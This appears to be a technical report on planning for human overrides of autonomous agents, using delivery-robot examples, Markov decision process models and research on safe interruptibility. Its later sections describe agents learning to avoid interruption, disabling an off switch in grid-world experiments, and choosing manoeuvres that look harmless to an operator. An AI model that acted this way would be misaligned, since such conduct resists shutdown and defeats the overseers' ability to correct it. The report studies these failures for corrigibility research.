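# Human takeover as an environment transition: modelling how a human override changes the state an agent reaches

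## What a human override does to an agent's plan

A human override happens when a person takes control of a system from an autonomous agent in the middle of an action. For example, the agent that plans a delivery robot's moves chooses to cross a road, and the robot rolls off the kerb. A remote operator watching the camera feed sees a car coming round the corner and stops the robot. The operator then drives it back to the near side and along the pavement to a spot clear of pedestrians, and lets go of the controls. The agent's intended state was the far pavement, but the robot is now in a state that the plan didn't include.

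An agent can plan for this if it has two quantities. The override probability is the chance that the person will take over a given action in a given state, and the human transition function gives the probability of each state the person might leave the system in. Here the action failed, but the robot also moved, and the transition function accounts for that movement. This function is less familiar and easy to overlook because people tend to think of an override as just a failed action.

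Some fleets use overrides routinely. Buntz (2025), in *DoorDash and Coco deploy robot fleet with remote operators for urban delivery*, described a service in Los Angeles and Chicago whose remote pilots took control at places such as busy intersections. The need for overrides is shrinking. Jones (2026) reported in *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets* that the robots' maker has since launched a model meant to run without remote drivers. Lee (2026) reported in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* that a fleet of more than 20 robots in Seoul covers 99.2% of its distance without human intervention. The fleet drives over 7,000 kilometres a month, so if that share holds, people are still involved for about 56 of those kilometres. A share of distance is also a poor guide to what happens at any one crossing, where an override may last only a few metres.

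Operators have the most reason to intervene at crossings. In Tallinn in October 2026, a delivery robot entered a crossing against a red light, and a bus driver braked hard to avoid it. Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026) reports that up to nine people were hurt and does not mention an override.

### The planning model

Planning research usually describes such a problem as a Markov decision process, a model of repeated choices whose results depend partly on chance. Its parts are these:

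- A state $s$ is a description of the situation, with everything in it that matters for the next choice. "At the near kerb" is a state of the robot, and so is "on the far pavement".
- An action $a$ is something the agent can do in a state. At the kerb the robot can start across or take a longer way round.
- The transition function $T(s,a,s')$ gives the probability that the next state is $s'$ when the agent carries out $a$ in $s$. Starting across usually puts the robot on the far pavement.
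- A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns an action to every state: at the kerb, cross; on the far pavement, head for the customer's door.
- A cost $C(s,a)$ is what an action uses up, and a reward is what it earns. Crossing costs the robot some seconds, and a finished delivery might earn it a reward.
- A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so that a reward $k$ steps away counts $\gamma^k$ times its size. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a delivery ten steps off is worth about a third of the same delivery now.

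"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The robot's chances of getting across from the kerb don't depend on how it got there, unless the designer includes that history in the state.

A delivery has an end, so a close relative of this model, the stochastic shortest path problem, fits it better. It has a start state and a goal state, every action before the goal has a positive cost, and the agent looks for the policy with the lowest expected total cost of reaching the goal. Once there, the agent stays at no cost. For the robot, the start is the shop and the goal is the customer's door. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) uses this form for a simulated campus delivery robot that has to navigate crosswalks and doors.

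The expected total cost from a state until the goal is the cost-to-go, $V^\pi(s)$. It is zero at the goal, and everywhere else it satisfies

$$V^\pi(s) = C(s,\pi(s)) + \sum_{s'} T(s,\pi(s),s')\,V^\pi(s').$$

An action's total expected cost is its immediate cost plus the average cost-to-go of the states it may lead to. An override can make that average wrong. The agent compares crossing with the longer way round by looking at the states that may follow each, but $T$ covers only what happens when the agent finishes its own action. If operators often take robots to a side street that $T$ gives no weight to, the agent averages over the wrong states and underestimates or overestimates the cost of crossing.

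After the override, a robot with a complete policy still has an action for the side street. Its mistake came earlier, at the kerb, when it compared its options. The problem is worse when the policy is incomplete. This is common because many real applications have too many states to plan for all of them before the first move, as Zilberstein (2015) points out in *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems*. An override can then put the system in a state it has no plan for yet. Zilberstein's worst case is a dead end, a state from which the system cannot reach its goal even with human help. An example is a Mars rover that has run down its battery and can no longer charge it. A careless operator could presumably put a delivery robot in a similar position.

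### Override, shutdown, veto and advice

People intervene in autonomous systems in several ways, and most of them ask less of the planning model than an override does.

A shutdown only ends the agent's action. If someone switches the robot off halfway across, it stays in the road, and what happens next depends on the traffic. A veto comes before the action begins. Basich and colleagues include a mode of operation, "verified autonomy", in which the agent has to ask before it acts. If the person approves, the action runs as $T$ describes. If the person disapproves, the state doesn't change, so the robot stays at the kerb. When a person gives advice, they supply information or a preference, and the agent still chooses the actions. For example, an operator might mark the next crossing along as the better one, and the robot would drive itself there.

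An override is the only one of the four interventions in which the human chooses what happens next. An engineer can model the other three mostly with what the agent already has, because the agent stops, stays where it is, or continues under $T$ with a different aim. To model an override, the engineer has to know something about the operator, such as whether they tend to reverse to the kerb or finish the crossing by hand.

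Some real cases combine a shutdown with an override. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, gives the example of a warehouse robot that goes outside to fetch boxes. When it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it indoors. Switching it off is a shutdown, but carrying it is an override in the sense used here, because the person picks the robot's next location. In the paper's formal model, an interruption instead makes the agent follow a fixed "interruption policy", such as stepping back from a cliff edge. A person or an automatic trigger decides when the policy starts, but its content is settled beforehand. This is easier to plan for than a live operator, because the designers can work out what the policy will do.

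*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) distinguishes a human override, in which the person takes control without the agent's agreement, from a coordinated handoff, in which both sides agree to the change. In this report, a coordinated handoff is a handover when control goes from the agent to the human and a handback when it returns.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

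"What if the operator takes over?" contains three questions. Will the human step in? Where will the system be afterwards? Who acts from there?

The override probability, written λ, is the chance that the human overrides the agent. It varies with the state and the action: an operator who never touches a robot on an empty pavement may well grab the controls on a busy road. Other probabilities in the literature look similar but mean something else. In *Flip-Team*, Banik and Hovakimyan (2026) model a human and an autonomous controller that share one system, and their $p$ is the chance that an override attempt succeeds once the human has decided to make it. Delay in the interface, for example, can make an attempt fail. Orseau and Armstrong similarly note that their interruption probability describes whether the agent is interrupted after someone has pressed the button, not how often anyone presses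 it. The two meanings can be confused, because *Principled Authority Switching* has switching rules of the same form as those in *Flip-Team* but describes $p$ as the human's propensity to override. If a success probability were used in place of λ, a stop button that works 99 times in 100 would be modelled as an operator who intervenes at 99 crossings in 100.

The second question concerns the human transition function, τ. The competence-aware work was not the first to assume that a person at the controls produces different results from the machine in the same set of states. *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014) gives the human operator and the autonomous controller separate transition functions. In its example, a robot arm puts objects in a box. The arm succeeds with 85% of small objects and 50% of large ones when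 it works alone, and with 95% and 75% when a person operates it remotely.

Their human function takes the operator's own action as its input, which makes sense when a joint policy decides what the operator does. In an override, the agent doesn't have that information. At the kerb it has only the state and the action it is about to attempt. Basich and colleagues therefore define τ as the probability that the human takes the system to $s'$, given that the agent attempted $a$ in $s$ and the human took over. This averages over the ways the operator might steer. It is a considerable simplification, but the only other information the agent needs when choosing an action is a record of where people have taken it before.

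λ and τ can change separately. One operator might step in at every third crossing and only ever nudge the robot back to the kerb. Another might hardly ever step in, but send the robot back to the shop each time. Counting overrides would make the first look like the bigger problem, and for the delivery time it could easily be the second.

The third question is who has control after the move, which the robot's location does not determine. Once the robot is in the side street, the operator may release control, keep it until the road is quiet, or drive the rest of the way. The cost-to-go of the side street under the agent's policy is the right number only if the agent drives on from there. Banik and Hovakimyan treat who has control as a separate variable from the physical state. In their model, the human can take control unilaterally, with success probability $p$, but control returns to the agent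 only if both act to transfer it. Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein, in *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems*, also include transfers of control in both directions in the planning problem. Basich and colleagues acknowledge that a transfer can be complex and take an indefinite time, but set the process aside to concentrate on which level of autonomy suits which situation.

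### Two lines of research

The idea of planning for human control comes from work on semi-autonomous systems, which Zilberstein defines as systems that can operate alone under some conditions but may need a person to reach their goals. He classifies them by what their planners take into account. A type I system plans as if it were the only actor. His example is the Roomba vacuum cleaner, which a person could carry to another floor even though its plan may not include that step. A type II system's planner accounts for possible human interventions and the uncertainty they bring. Zilberstein considered this hard because people learn, get tired, respond late and make mistakes, and he wrote in 2015 that effective general frameworks for representing human actions did not yet exist.

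Research on adjustable autonomy, which studies systems that change how much they do by themselves, had already laid part of the groundwork. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) treats a plan as a sequence of transfers. An agent might try to make a decision, reorder the team's tasks to gain time, try again, and finally pass the decision to the user. Markov decision processes suited this because they weigh costs against uncertain benefits several steps ahead. In that scheme, though, the agent plans the transfers itself. Basich and colleagues later built a competence-aware system, in which the agent chooses a level of autonomy along with each action, and added a learned model of human feedback that includes takeovers the agent did not ask for. More recently, *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes the same kind of decision rule for AI software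 agents that must choose between acting, requesting information, seeking authorization and returning control.

Work on interruptible agents started from a worry about learning. Orseau and Armstrong consider an agent that learns from rewards while a human supervises it with a red button. If interruptions reduce the agent's reward, it may learn to avoid them, even by disabling the button. They argue that this happens because the agent treats interruptions as part of its task, when they ought to be external to it. They call the property they want safe interruptibility. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky treats the problem as part of corrigibility, the broader project of building advanced agents that let their creators correct mistakes.

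A type II planner must model the operator to plan for the state the operator will leave it in, whereas Orseau and Armstrong want an agent to keep acting as if it will never be interrupted again, even after many interruptions.

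## Writing the override into the transition function

To plan around an operator, an agent needs the operator's behaviour in the same form as the rest of its model: as probabilities of next states. Basich and colleagues provide this with a human feedback model that has four parts, ⟨Σ, λ, ρ, τ⟩:

- Σ is the set of signals the agent can receive from the human. Their running example has four of them: approval, disapproval, override and no signal.
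- λ, the feedback profile, gives the probability of each signal when the agent attempts an action. It depends on the state, the action, the level of autonomy the agent picks for that action, and the level it used just before.
- ρ, the human cost, is what the attempt costs the person, for example in attention or work.
- τ is the human transition function from the previous section.

The override probability is one entry in the feedback profile, λ(override), and from here on a bare λ means that entry.

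λ depends on the previous level, so an operator who was already supervising the robot can be more or less likely to step in than one who wasn't. τ takes no level, so the human's destination depends only on the state and the attempted action. ρ takes no signal, so an engineer has to enter the cost of an override as an average. If an override costs the operator $c$ and happens with probability λ, the attempt adds $\lambda c$ to the plan's cost.

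A competence-aware system combines this feedback model with a domain model, here the delivery robot's stochastic shortest path problem, and an autonomy model. The autonomy model contains the levels of autonomy, the cost of acting at each level, and an "autonomy profile" of the levels the agent may use for each action in each state. The result is a larger stochastic shortest path problem. Each of its states pairs a domain state with the level last used, and each of its actions pairs a domain action with a level. Its cost combines the action, level and human costs, in the simplest case as a weighted sum.

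### The transition rule at each level

The running example has four levels of autonomy, and each has its own line in the transition rule:

$$\bar T = \begin{cases} \tau(s,a,s') & \text{no autonomy}\\ \lambda(\text{approval})\,T(s,a,s') + \lambda(\text{disapproval})\,[s=s'] & \text{verified autonomy}\\ \lambda(\text{no signal})\,T(s,a,s') + \lambda(\text{override})\,\tau(s,a,s') & \text{supervised autonomy}\\ T(s,a,s') & \text{unsupervised autonomy} \end{cases}$$

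With no autonomy, a person performs the action for the agent, so the next state follows τ.

With verified autonomy, the agent asks before acting and stays in its current state if the human refuses. The bracket $[s=s']$ equals 1 when the next state is the current one and 0 otherwise. The agent always gets an answer at this level, so the probabilities of approval and refusal add up to 1. This line works only where the agent can safely wait for the answer. In the paper's second domain, a car moves into the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle, and once there it can't safely stop and wait for a reply. Basich and colleagues therefore allow verified autonomy before the car enters the lane but not inside it. In the lane, the car can drive itself only under supervision and relies on the human to take over if the situation becomes dangerous.

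Under supervised autonomy, the agent acts while a person watches, and it receives either an override or no signal. These two probabilities also add up to 1, so the line becomes the combined transition function, $(1-\lambda)T + \lambda\tau$. An override can occur only in this line. The simulated campus delivery robot starts with only the first two levels at crosswalks and doors, so nobody can override it there until a person has allowed it to try supervised autonomy.

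With unsupervised autonomy, no human is involved and $T$ applies alone.

### The crossing in numbers

Suppose the delivery robot at the kerb plans to cross under supervision, and the operator overrides one crossing in five, so λ = 0.2. The other numbers, in the table, are illustrative. The costs-to-go can be in any unit, such as minutes. They include the crossing itself, and the override adds nothing to them.

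| Next state | Without override (T) | After override (τ) | Combined | Cost-to-go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far side | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.84 | 10 |
| Stuck in the road | 0.05 | 0 | 0.04 | 60 |
| Held at the kerb | 0 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 20 |
| On a detour | 0 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 40 |

The intended state $s^*$ is the far side. The robot misses it with probability

$$1 - \big[(1-\lambda)\,T(s^*) + \lambda\,\tau(s^*)\big] = 1 - (0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.4) = 0.16.$$

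Of this, 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 comes from the robot getting stuck by itself and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 comes from overrides. Counting every override as a failed crossing would give 0.24, which is too high because in 8 crossings out of 100 the operator takes over and finishes the crossing by hand.

The expected cost is an average of the same kind. Crossings without an override cost 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 60 = 12.5 on average. After an override the average is 0.5 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × 40 = 18. Crossing therefore costs

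$$0.8 \times 12.5 + 0.2 \times 18 = 13.6.$$

The robot could also use an underpass, which has a cost of 15 and where the operator never intervenes. Crossing still has the lower cost, and an agent that ignored overrides would also cross, estimating the cost at 12.5. With this τ, crossing has a cost of 12.5 + 5.5λ, so including the override would change the decision if the operator overrode more than about 45% of crossings. Adding a cost of 7 per override for the operator's effort would make the two routes equal, because it would raise the expected cost of crossing by 0.2 × 7 = 1.4, from 13.6 to 15.

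τ can change the decision by itself. If the operator always held the robot at the kerb after an override, crossing would cost 0.8 × 12.5 + 0.2 × 20 = 14, and the robot should cross. If the operator always sent it on the detour, crossing would cost 18, and it should take the underpass. The override probability is 0.2 in both cases and the probability of missing the far side is 0.24 in both. The miss probability is a useful warning that plans are breaking, but the agent can't choose a route with it.

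The mixture is exact only if $T$ describes the crossings that the operator left alone. The transition rule uses the same $T$ for supervised and unsupervised operation, which is right only if the operator intervenes equally often in crossings that would have gone well and crossings that would have gone badly. A competent operator presumably intervenes more often in those that would have gone badly. Suppose the operator's 20 overrides in every 100 crossings include all 5 in which the robot would have got stuck. The other 80 then all reach the far side, and the true cost is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 18 = 11.6, which is less than the 12.5 with no operator. An engineer who measured $T$ without supervision would calculate 13.6, because the formula would include stuck robots that the operator prevented.

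### Deriving τ from a human policy

Agents can learn λ and τ from records of past overrides. An engineer without such records can sometimes build τ from parts the model already has. Suppose a person who takes over picks another action $b$ from the agent's own list. The human policy $\pi_H(b \mid s,a)$ gives the probability of each choice, and it depends on $a$ because the person is reacting to what the robot was attempting. If the system responds to $b$ just as it would if the agent had chosen it, it reaches $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s,b)$, which is the same quantity as $T(s,b,s')$. Summing over the person's possible choices gives

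$$\tau(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_b \pi_H(b \mid s,a)\,T(s' \mid s,b).$$

*Q-OIL* (2026), on learning from human interventions, similarly models the human with a gating function for when to intervene and a policy for how to intervene. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, also keep the environment's dynamics fixed and let the executed action differ from the one the agent selected. When the formula for τ holds, treating the override as a modified action gives the same next-state probabilities as the mixture, although an agent may plan differently under the two descriptions.

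At the crossing, say the operator backs up to the kerb with probability 0.5, drives across with probability 0.4 and takes the detour with probability 0.1. Backing up and taking the detour always work, while driving across succeeds 95% of the time, as it does for the robot. The formula gives 0.5 for the kerb, 0.38 for the far side, 0.1 for the detour and 0.02 for getting stuck. The average cost after an override rises from 18 to 19, and the cost of crossing rises from 13.6 to 13.8.

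But in the table the robot never gets stuck after an override. If the human sometimes drove across and the robot's own $T$ still applied, some attempts would fail, so no such policy could produce that τ. The table therefore describes an operator who drives better than the robot.

The derivation is safe when the human and the agent act through the same machinery. Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2026), in *A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy*, adopt this condition in their bridge-crossing example, where the robot carries out the basic actions whether the human or the agent chooses them. The condition would also hold for a remote operator who selects from the robot's own set of manoeuvres.

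Summing over the agent's actions fails if the person can do things the agent can't. An operator with a joystick may steer at speeds or angles that the planner never uses, and a passer-by can pick the robot up. The sum then has to run over the human's actions, and each action needs its own transition probabilities.

It also fails if the same action works differently under manual control. Fu and Topcu describe a robot that can move north, south, east or west over four kinds of ground. Under its own controller, it reaches the right cell 95% of the time on pavement, 80% on grass, 75% on gravel and 65% on sand. With a human operator, the rates are 95%, 90%, 85% and 80%. Using the robot's $T$ for both would work on pavement, but on sand it would understate the operator's success rate by 15 percentage points per move, and the errors would add up over a longer drive.

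The remedy for both problems is to give the human a separate action set $A_H$ and transition function $T_H$:

$$\tau(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{b \in A_H} \pi_H(b \mid s,a)\,T_H(s' \mid s,b).$$

In *Optimizing Delegation Between Human and AI Collaborative Agents*, Fuchs, Passarella and Conti use a sum of this form for a manager that decides whether a human or an AI system should act next. Their simulated agents move through the same grid in steps of one, two or three cells, and each must be able to reach the states the other can reach, so that neither has to act in a state outside its own model. An override needs a similar condition. Every place where the operator might leave the robot must be a state in the model, because τ assigns probability only to those states.

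The transition function can also be wrong when the operator sees more than the robot's state records. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that judges a crosswalk only by the number of vehicles nearby, while the human also considers visibility, the time of day or the weather. An operator like this would drive across mostly when the view is clear. The robot's $T$ for crossing averages over clear and obstructed views, so it underestimates the chance of success when the operator chooses to cross. This happens even if the operator has the same actions and motors as the robot, because the operator's choice of $b$ depends on information missing from $s$.

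τ may also depend on why the person took control. The transition rule uses the same τ when a human performs the action from the start as when a human interrupts it. Applied to the table, this means that an operator whom the robot asks to drive it across would get it there only 40% of the time. That is implausible, since the 40% describes operators who took over because something looked wrong. The general definition of a competence-aware system avoids the problem, because it allows a separate transition function for each level. An engineer can use this freedom to estimate one τ for requested driving and another for overrides.

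### Recording who has control

With a one-step τ, the whole override is a single transition. However long the operator drives, that transition goes from the state at the start of the crossing to the state at handback, where the agent acts again.

A stochastic shortest path problem has no discounting, so the expected cost of an override depends only on where the system ends up and the cost incurred while the operator drives. If the engineer includes that driving cost, one-step τ gives the right total even for a long drive. With discounting, the duration matters too. Fuchs and colleagues summarise the standard tool for this, the semi-Markov decision process, in which one choice can last a random number of steps. It weights each possible end state by $\gamma^k$, where $k$ is the number of steps until the end. With γ = 0.9, a reward that follows a ten-step override keeps 35% of its value, whereas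 a one-step model would give it 90%.

One-step τ can't describe anything that happens during the override, such as a request from the agent to have control back or an operator who keeps control longer on some days than on others. Wray and colleagues make room for this by recording the controller in the state. Their semi-autonomous system is a tuple of seven parts:

- a set of actors, here the human and the agent
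- states, each of which pairs a domain state $s$ with the actor $c$ now in control
- actions, each of which pairs a domain action $a$ with the actor $\hat c$ that should have control next
- a transition function
- a cost function
- a set of goal states
- a set of live states, in which the actor in control is able to act

The transition function combines a separate function $T_c$ for each actor with a control-transfer function, written η here, which gives the chance that an attempted transfer leaves actor $c'$ in control. (In the paper the symbol for it is ρ, and λ stands for the human.) The rule is

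$$T_+ = \begin{cases} T_c(s,a,s') & \text{if } c = \hat c = c'\\ T_c(s,a,s')\;\eta(c' \mid s,c,\hat c) & \text{if } c \neq \hat c\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the first line, the same actor keeps control and the system moves as it does under that actor. In the second, the plan includes an attempt to transfer control. The current actor still makes this move, and η determines who has control afterwards. The last line gives probability zero to a change of control without such an attempt.

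An uninvited override is such a change, so the rule needs an extra term for it. When the agent is in control and does not seek a transfer, it should keep control and reach $s'$ with probability $(1-\lambda)T(s' \mid s,a)$. The human should take control and the system should reach $s'$ with probability $\lambda\,\tau_1(s' \mid s,a)$, where $\tau_1$ describes only the human's first move. The human's own transition function then applies until a handback.

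At the crossing, this makes the cost of being held at the kerb a result instead of an input to the table. Suppose each step that the operator holds the robot there costs 1, and the robot tries the crossing again once it regains control. If the operator hands back control with a probability of about 0.16 at each step, the wait averages 6.4 steps and being held at the kerb costs 6.4 + 13.6 = 20, the figure in the table. If the average wait grew to 19 steps, crossing would cost 15, the same as the underpass. With any longer average wait, the robot should take the underpass, even though the operator overrides just as often and makes the same choices between kerb, far side and detour. An agent with one-step τ would account for this change only if it were given a new cost-to-go for the kerb from outside.

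Recording who is in control also lets a plan include places where only one actor can operate. In Wray and colleagues' driving example, the human can drive on every road but the vehicle can drive only on some. If the vehicle is in control on a road it can't drive, it has reached a dead end. A one-step model, in which the agent always acts after the override, can't easily represent an operator who moves a robot onto such a road and has to stay in control until the robot leaves it.

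These models differ on when a takeover takes effect. In Wray and colleagues' rule, the old controller still makes the current move. In the model by Banik and Hovakimyan, the next physical state depends on the new controller, so a successful takeover changes the current move. A robot rolling into a road would travel one more step under the first rule than under the second before the operator's command took effect. The designer should therefore account for the control link's delay when choosing the length of a step.

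Banik and Hovakimyan also calculate when the human should intervene, so their model doesn't need λ as an input. The human attempts an override only when the expected saving from human control is at least the cost of taking over divided by the probability that the attempt succeeds. If taking over costs 3 and attempts succeed 60% of the time, the saving has to be at least 5. The calculation assumes that the human and the agent minimise the same cost. Real operators may know things the agent doesn't, or give pedestrians more weight than its cost function does, so an estimate of what they do is often the safer input.

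### Adding memory, attention and context

An override also changes the memory of agents that have one. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, study simulated drones whose controllers summarise past observations in a hidden state, because the sensors show only part of the traffic. When a pilot or safety system takes over, the controller's commands have no effect, but its hidden state keeps updating on the results of manoeuvres it did not command. They found that less information about the task could then be recovered from the hidden state, and that the risk of collision after handback rose. Their best redesign, which gives the controller information about the interruption, cut collisions after interruptions by 74% compared with a standard controller. For such agents, a τ that covers only positions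 is incomplete, because two drones in the same place can behave differently if one has just come out of an override.

The state could also include the operator's attention, as Fu and Topcu's model does. In their model, requests from the machine can raise or lower attention. In their terrain example, attention can be low, moderate or high, and the operator can take control only when it is high. A joint policy also plans these switches, so to model uninvited overrides, an engineer would make λ depend on the attention level.

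This allows overrides to come in runs. Suppose an operator watches the robot on 40% of its trips and overrides half the crossings on those trips. The average λ is still 0.2. If a trip has two such crossings, a model with a constant λ gives a 0.04 chance that the operator overrides both, but the true chance is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10. The first override also shows the robot that someone is watching, so the override probability at the second crossing is 0.5. Crossing then costs 12.5 + 5.5 × 0.5 = 15.25, which makes the underpass the better route, but a robot with a constant λ would still cross.

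In Fu and Topcu's model, attention determines whether the human can take control but not how well the human drives. They name this as a limitation, since a bored or tired operator may perform worse. To model this in the terms used here, both τ and λ would have to depend on attention.

Shekhar and colleagues extend the idea from attention to the whole interaction context, which covers who has the initiative, how responsive the other side is, and whether the task is running normally or in recovery. Their fuller treatment, *From Proposal to Execution* (2026), defines a state as a task state, an autonomy level and an attention level. The agent's proposal and the human's response lead to one of several outcomes, each with its own transition function. When the human refuses to authorise an action, the human takes control and does something else, whereas in Basich and colleagues' verified autonomy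 a refusal leaves the state unchanged. If a robot asked to cross a street and was refused, it would wait at the kerb in Basich and colleagues' model, but in Shekhar and colleagues' model the operator might already be driving it down the street. A recovery outcome covers cases where the interaction breaks down because the human isn't paying attention, and a fallback policy takes over without anyone having decided to intervene.

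*From Proposal to Execution* shows experimentally that context can change the best action. In an 8 × 9 grid with three bridges, a robot advises a simulated human where to go. At one spot above a bridge, the best advice is to move left when the human's attention is medium or lower, and to cross the bridge when it is high. The probability that the human accepts the advice to cross rises from 0.70 at medium attention to 0.82 at high attention. Because the researchers specified the human's behaviour, the result shows how the model works but is not evidence about real operators.

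Modelling real interventions may require still more history. *Q-OIL* collected interventions from people and models the decision to step in as dependent on the task's progress over time, which the current state alone doesn't capture. A person might override a robot that has stood at the kerb for two minutes but not one that has just arrived. An engineer can restore the Markov property by adding a measure of recent progress to the state.

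A Markov decision process can express all of these models. Shekhar and colleagues point out that a rich enough transition function could contain everything in theirs, but that keeping the human's decision separate from its physical effects lets a designer change one without rewriting the other. Likewise, λ and τ keep their form when $s$ includes the controller, the operator's attention or the time at the kerb. However, recording the controller doubles the number of states, and three attention levels triple it again, with a separate λ and τ for each combination. The robot can log who has control, but it usually has to infer whether the operator is watching.

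## Choosing whether the agent should plan around overrides

An agent that plans with the combined transition function treats the operator much as it treats traffic, as part of the environment that affects where its actions lead. The alternative is to treat an override as a change to the action the system executes (action modification) and to plan as if no such change will happen.

If the operator overrides one crossing in five, the robot crosses whether or not it plans around overrides. If the operator overrode half of all crossings, a robot that plans around overrides would take the underpass, while one that ignores them would keep crossing and lose control half the time.

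### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong want an agent to ignore overrides when it plans, and their example of a warehouse robot shows why. The robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, because the outside boxes matter more. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person carries the robot indoors and the interrupted trip gets no reward. If we ignore the walk out, a trip is now worth 0.5 on average, less than sorting, so the robot learns to stay inside even though the outside boxes matter as much as before. Deleting the interrupted trips from the training data to fix this is likely to introduce another bias.

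Their solution is to leave the agent's observations alone and change its behaviour for a while. An "interruption operator" turns the agent's policy π into an interruptible one:

$$\mathrm{INT}_\theta(\pi)(a \mid h) = \theta\, I(h)\,\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}(a \mid h) + \big(1-\theta\, I(h)\big)\,\pi(a \mid h).$$

Here $h$ is the history of actions and observations so far, $I(h)$ determines whether that history calls for an interruption, $\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}$ is the interruption policy, and θ caps the probability that the interruption goes ahead. The formula has the same form as the combined transition function, but it mixes two policies instead of two distributions over next states. In the agent's records, an interruption looks as if the agent had chosen to step back from the cliff.

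An agent is safely interruptible if the interruptions have no lasting effect on what it learns. More exactly, starting from the histories that the interrupted agent produces, its own policy must come to perform as well as the policy that would be best if no interruption ever happened again. The cap θ also has to rise towards 1, so that eventually almost every interruption that $I$ calls for takes place, but slowly enough for the agent to keep trying every action in every state. An agent that people always stop at the kerb never learns what happens when it crosses. On a real road, this would mean disregarding some of the operator's commands at random early in training, which few operators would accept.

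A two-state example proves that an agent following the best policy given the interruptions is not safely interruptible. The discount factor is 0.5. In state 1, action $b$ gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps the agent there, while action $a$ gives a reward of 1 and leads to state 2. In state 2, $a$ gives a reward of 1 again, but a person may interrupt the agent and force it to take $b$, which gives a reward of 0 there.

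- Without interruptions, always taking $a$ is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2.
- If interruptions succeed at least half the time, always taking $a$ is worth at most 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.75. The last term generously assumes full reward from the third step on.
- Always taking $b$ in state 1 is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8, because the agent never enters the state where people interrupt it.

With these numbers, an agent that maximises its reward with interruptions included therefore stays in state 1 whenever θ is above 0.4. This choice is optimal for that reward, so more training won't change it or close the gap of 0.2 to the uninterrupted optimum.

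### Why Q-learning ignores interruptions and Sarsa does not

Some common learning algorithms already have the property. Q-learning keeps a table $Q(s,a)$ of how much discounted reward it expects after taking action $a$ in state $s$. When an action pays $r$ and leads to $s'$, the algorithm moves the entry towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

The maximum covers every action the agent could take in $s'$, so it doesn't depend on which action is actually taken there. If an operator takes over in $s'$ and chooses a worse action, the value of the step that led to $s'$ stays the same.

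Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, moves $Q(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the action the system actually took next. If the operator chose that action and it had a low value, the low value passes back to the previous step and then to earlier ones. Sarsa therefore learns the value of its policy with interruptions included, and in the two-state example it ends up choosing $b$. A one-line change fixes this by drawing the $a'$ used in the update from the agent's own policy instead of using the executed action. Orseau and Armstrong prove that this "Safe Sarsa" is safely interruptible.

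They also prove a weaker version, in which the gap vanishes on average over time, for an idealised agent that learns to act well in every deterministic computable environment, though no computer could run it. This agent is a counterexample to the idea that a sufficiently intelligent agent must come to resist interruption. They leave open whether the same repair works for algorithms that search for a good policy directly, without a table of values.

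### The off switch and the whisky

Langlois and Everitt studied that question with a more general model, the modified-action Markov decision process. It adds a function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$ to an ordinary decision process, giving the probability that the system executes action $a$ in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. The interruption operator is a special case. The function can also describe a worn motor, a safety filter or a supervisor who inspects the whole policy before letting the robot move.

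In an ordinary decision process, the usual ways of stating what a learning algorithm should find all lead to the same policies. Once something modifies the actions, they come apart:

- Reward maximisation looks for the policy that earns the most in practice. An evolution strategy, which tries out variations of a policy and builds on the ones that score well, works this way. It responds to every modification that affects its reward.
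- Bellman optimality, the objective behind Q-learning, values each action as if the agent's best choice will follow it. It doesn't respond to modifications at all.
- The policy-value objective, behind Sarsa, values each action by what follows under the current policy. If "what follows" means the action the policy would choose, modifications again have no effect. Langlois and Everitt call this version Virtual Sarsa, and it uses the same repair as Safe Sarsa. If it means the executed action, the agent takes account of later modifications but not of one to its present action. This version is Empirical Sarsa.

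At a crossing, a robot that responds to later modifications of its actions has a reason to move to places where the operator will interfere less. If it also responds to modification of its current action, it has a reason to choose manoeuvres that look harmless to the operator.

The researchers tested the four algorithms in two small grid worlds adapted from earlier work by Leike and colleagues. In one, the agent has to reach a goal past a square where a supervisor permanently stops it half the time, unless it first detours to a button that disables the off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky stands on the direct route to the goal. Drinking it brings a small reward, but random moves, mostly away from the goal, then replace nine in ten of the agent's actions.

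| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

No algorithm behaved as intended in both the off-switch and whisky environments. The agents that left the switch alone drank the whisky, and those that avoided the whisky disabled the switch. Both environments replace the agent's actions with others, and each algorithm either accounts for this in both or ignores it in both. A designer wants the agent to plan around the whisky's effect but not the supervisor's overrides, and the algorithm can't tell the two cases apart from the data. Virtual Sarsa was also less stable than it appears in the table. Its individual runs with the off switch moved back and forth between strategies, probably because the learning rate was fixed.

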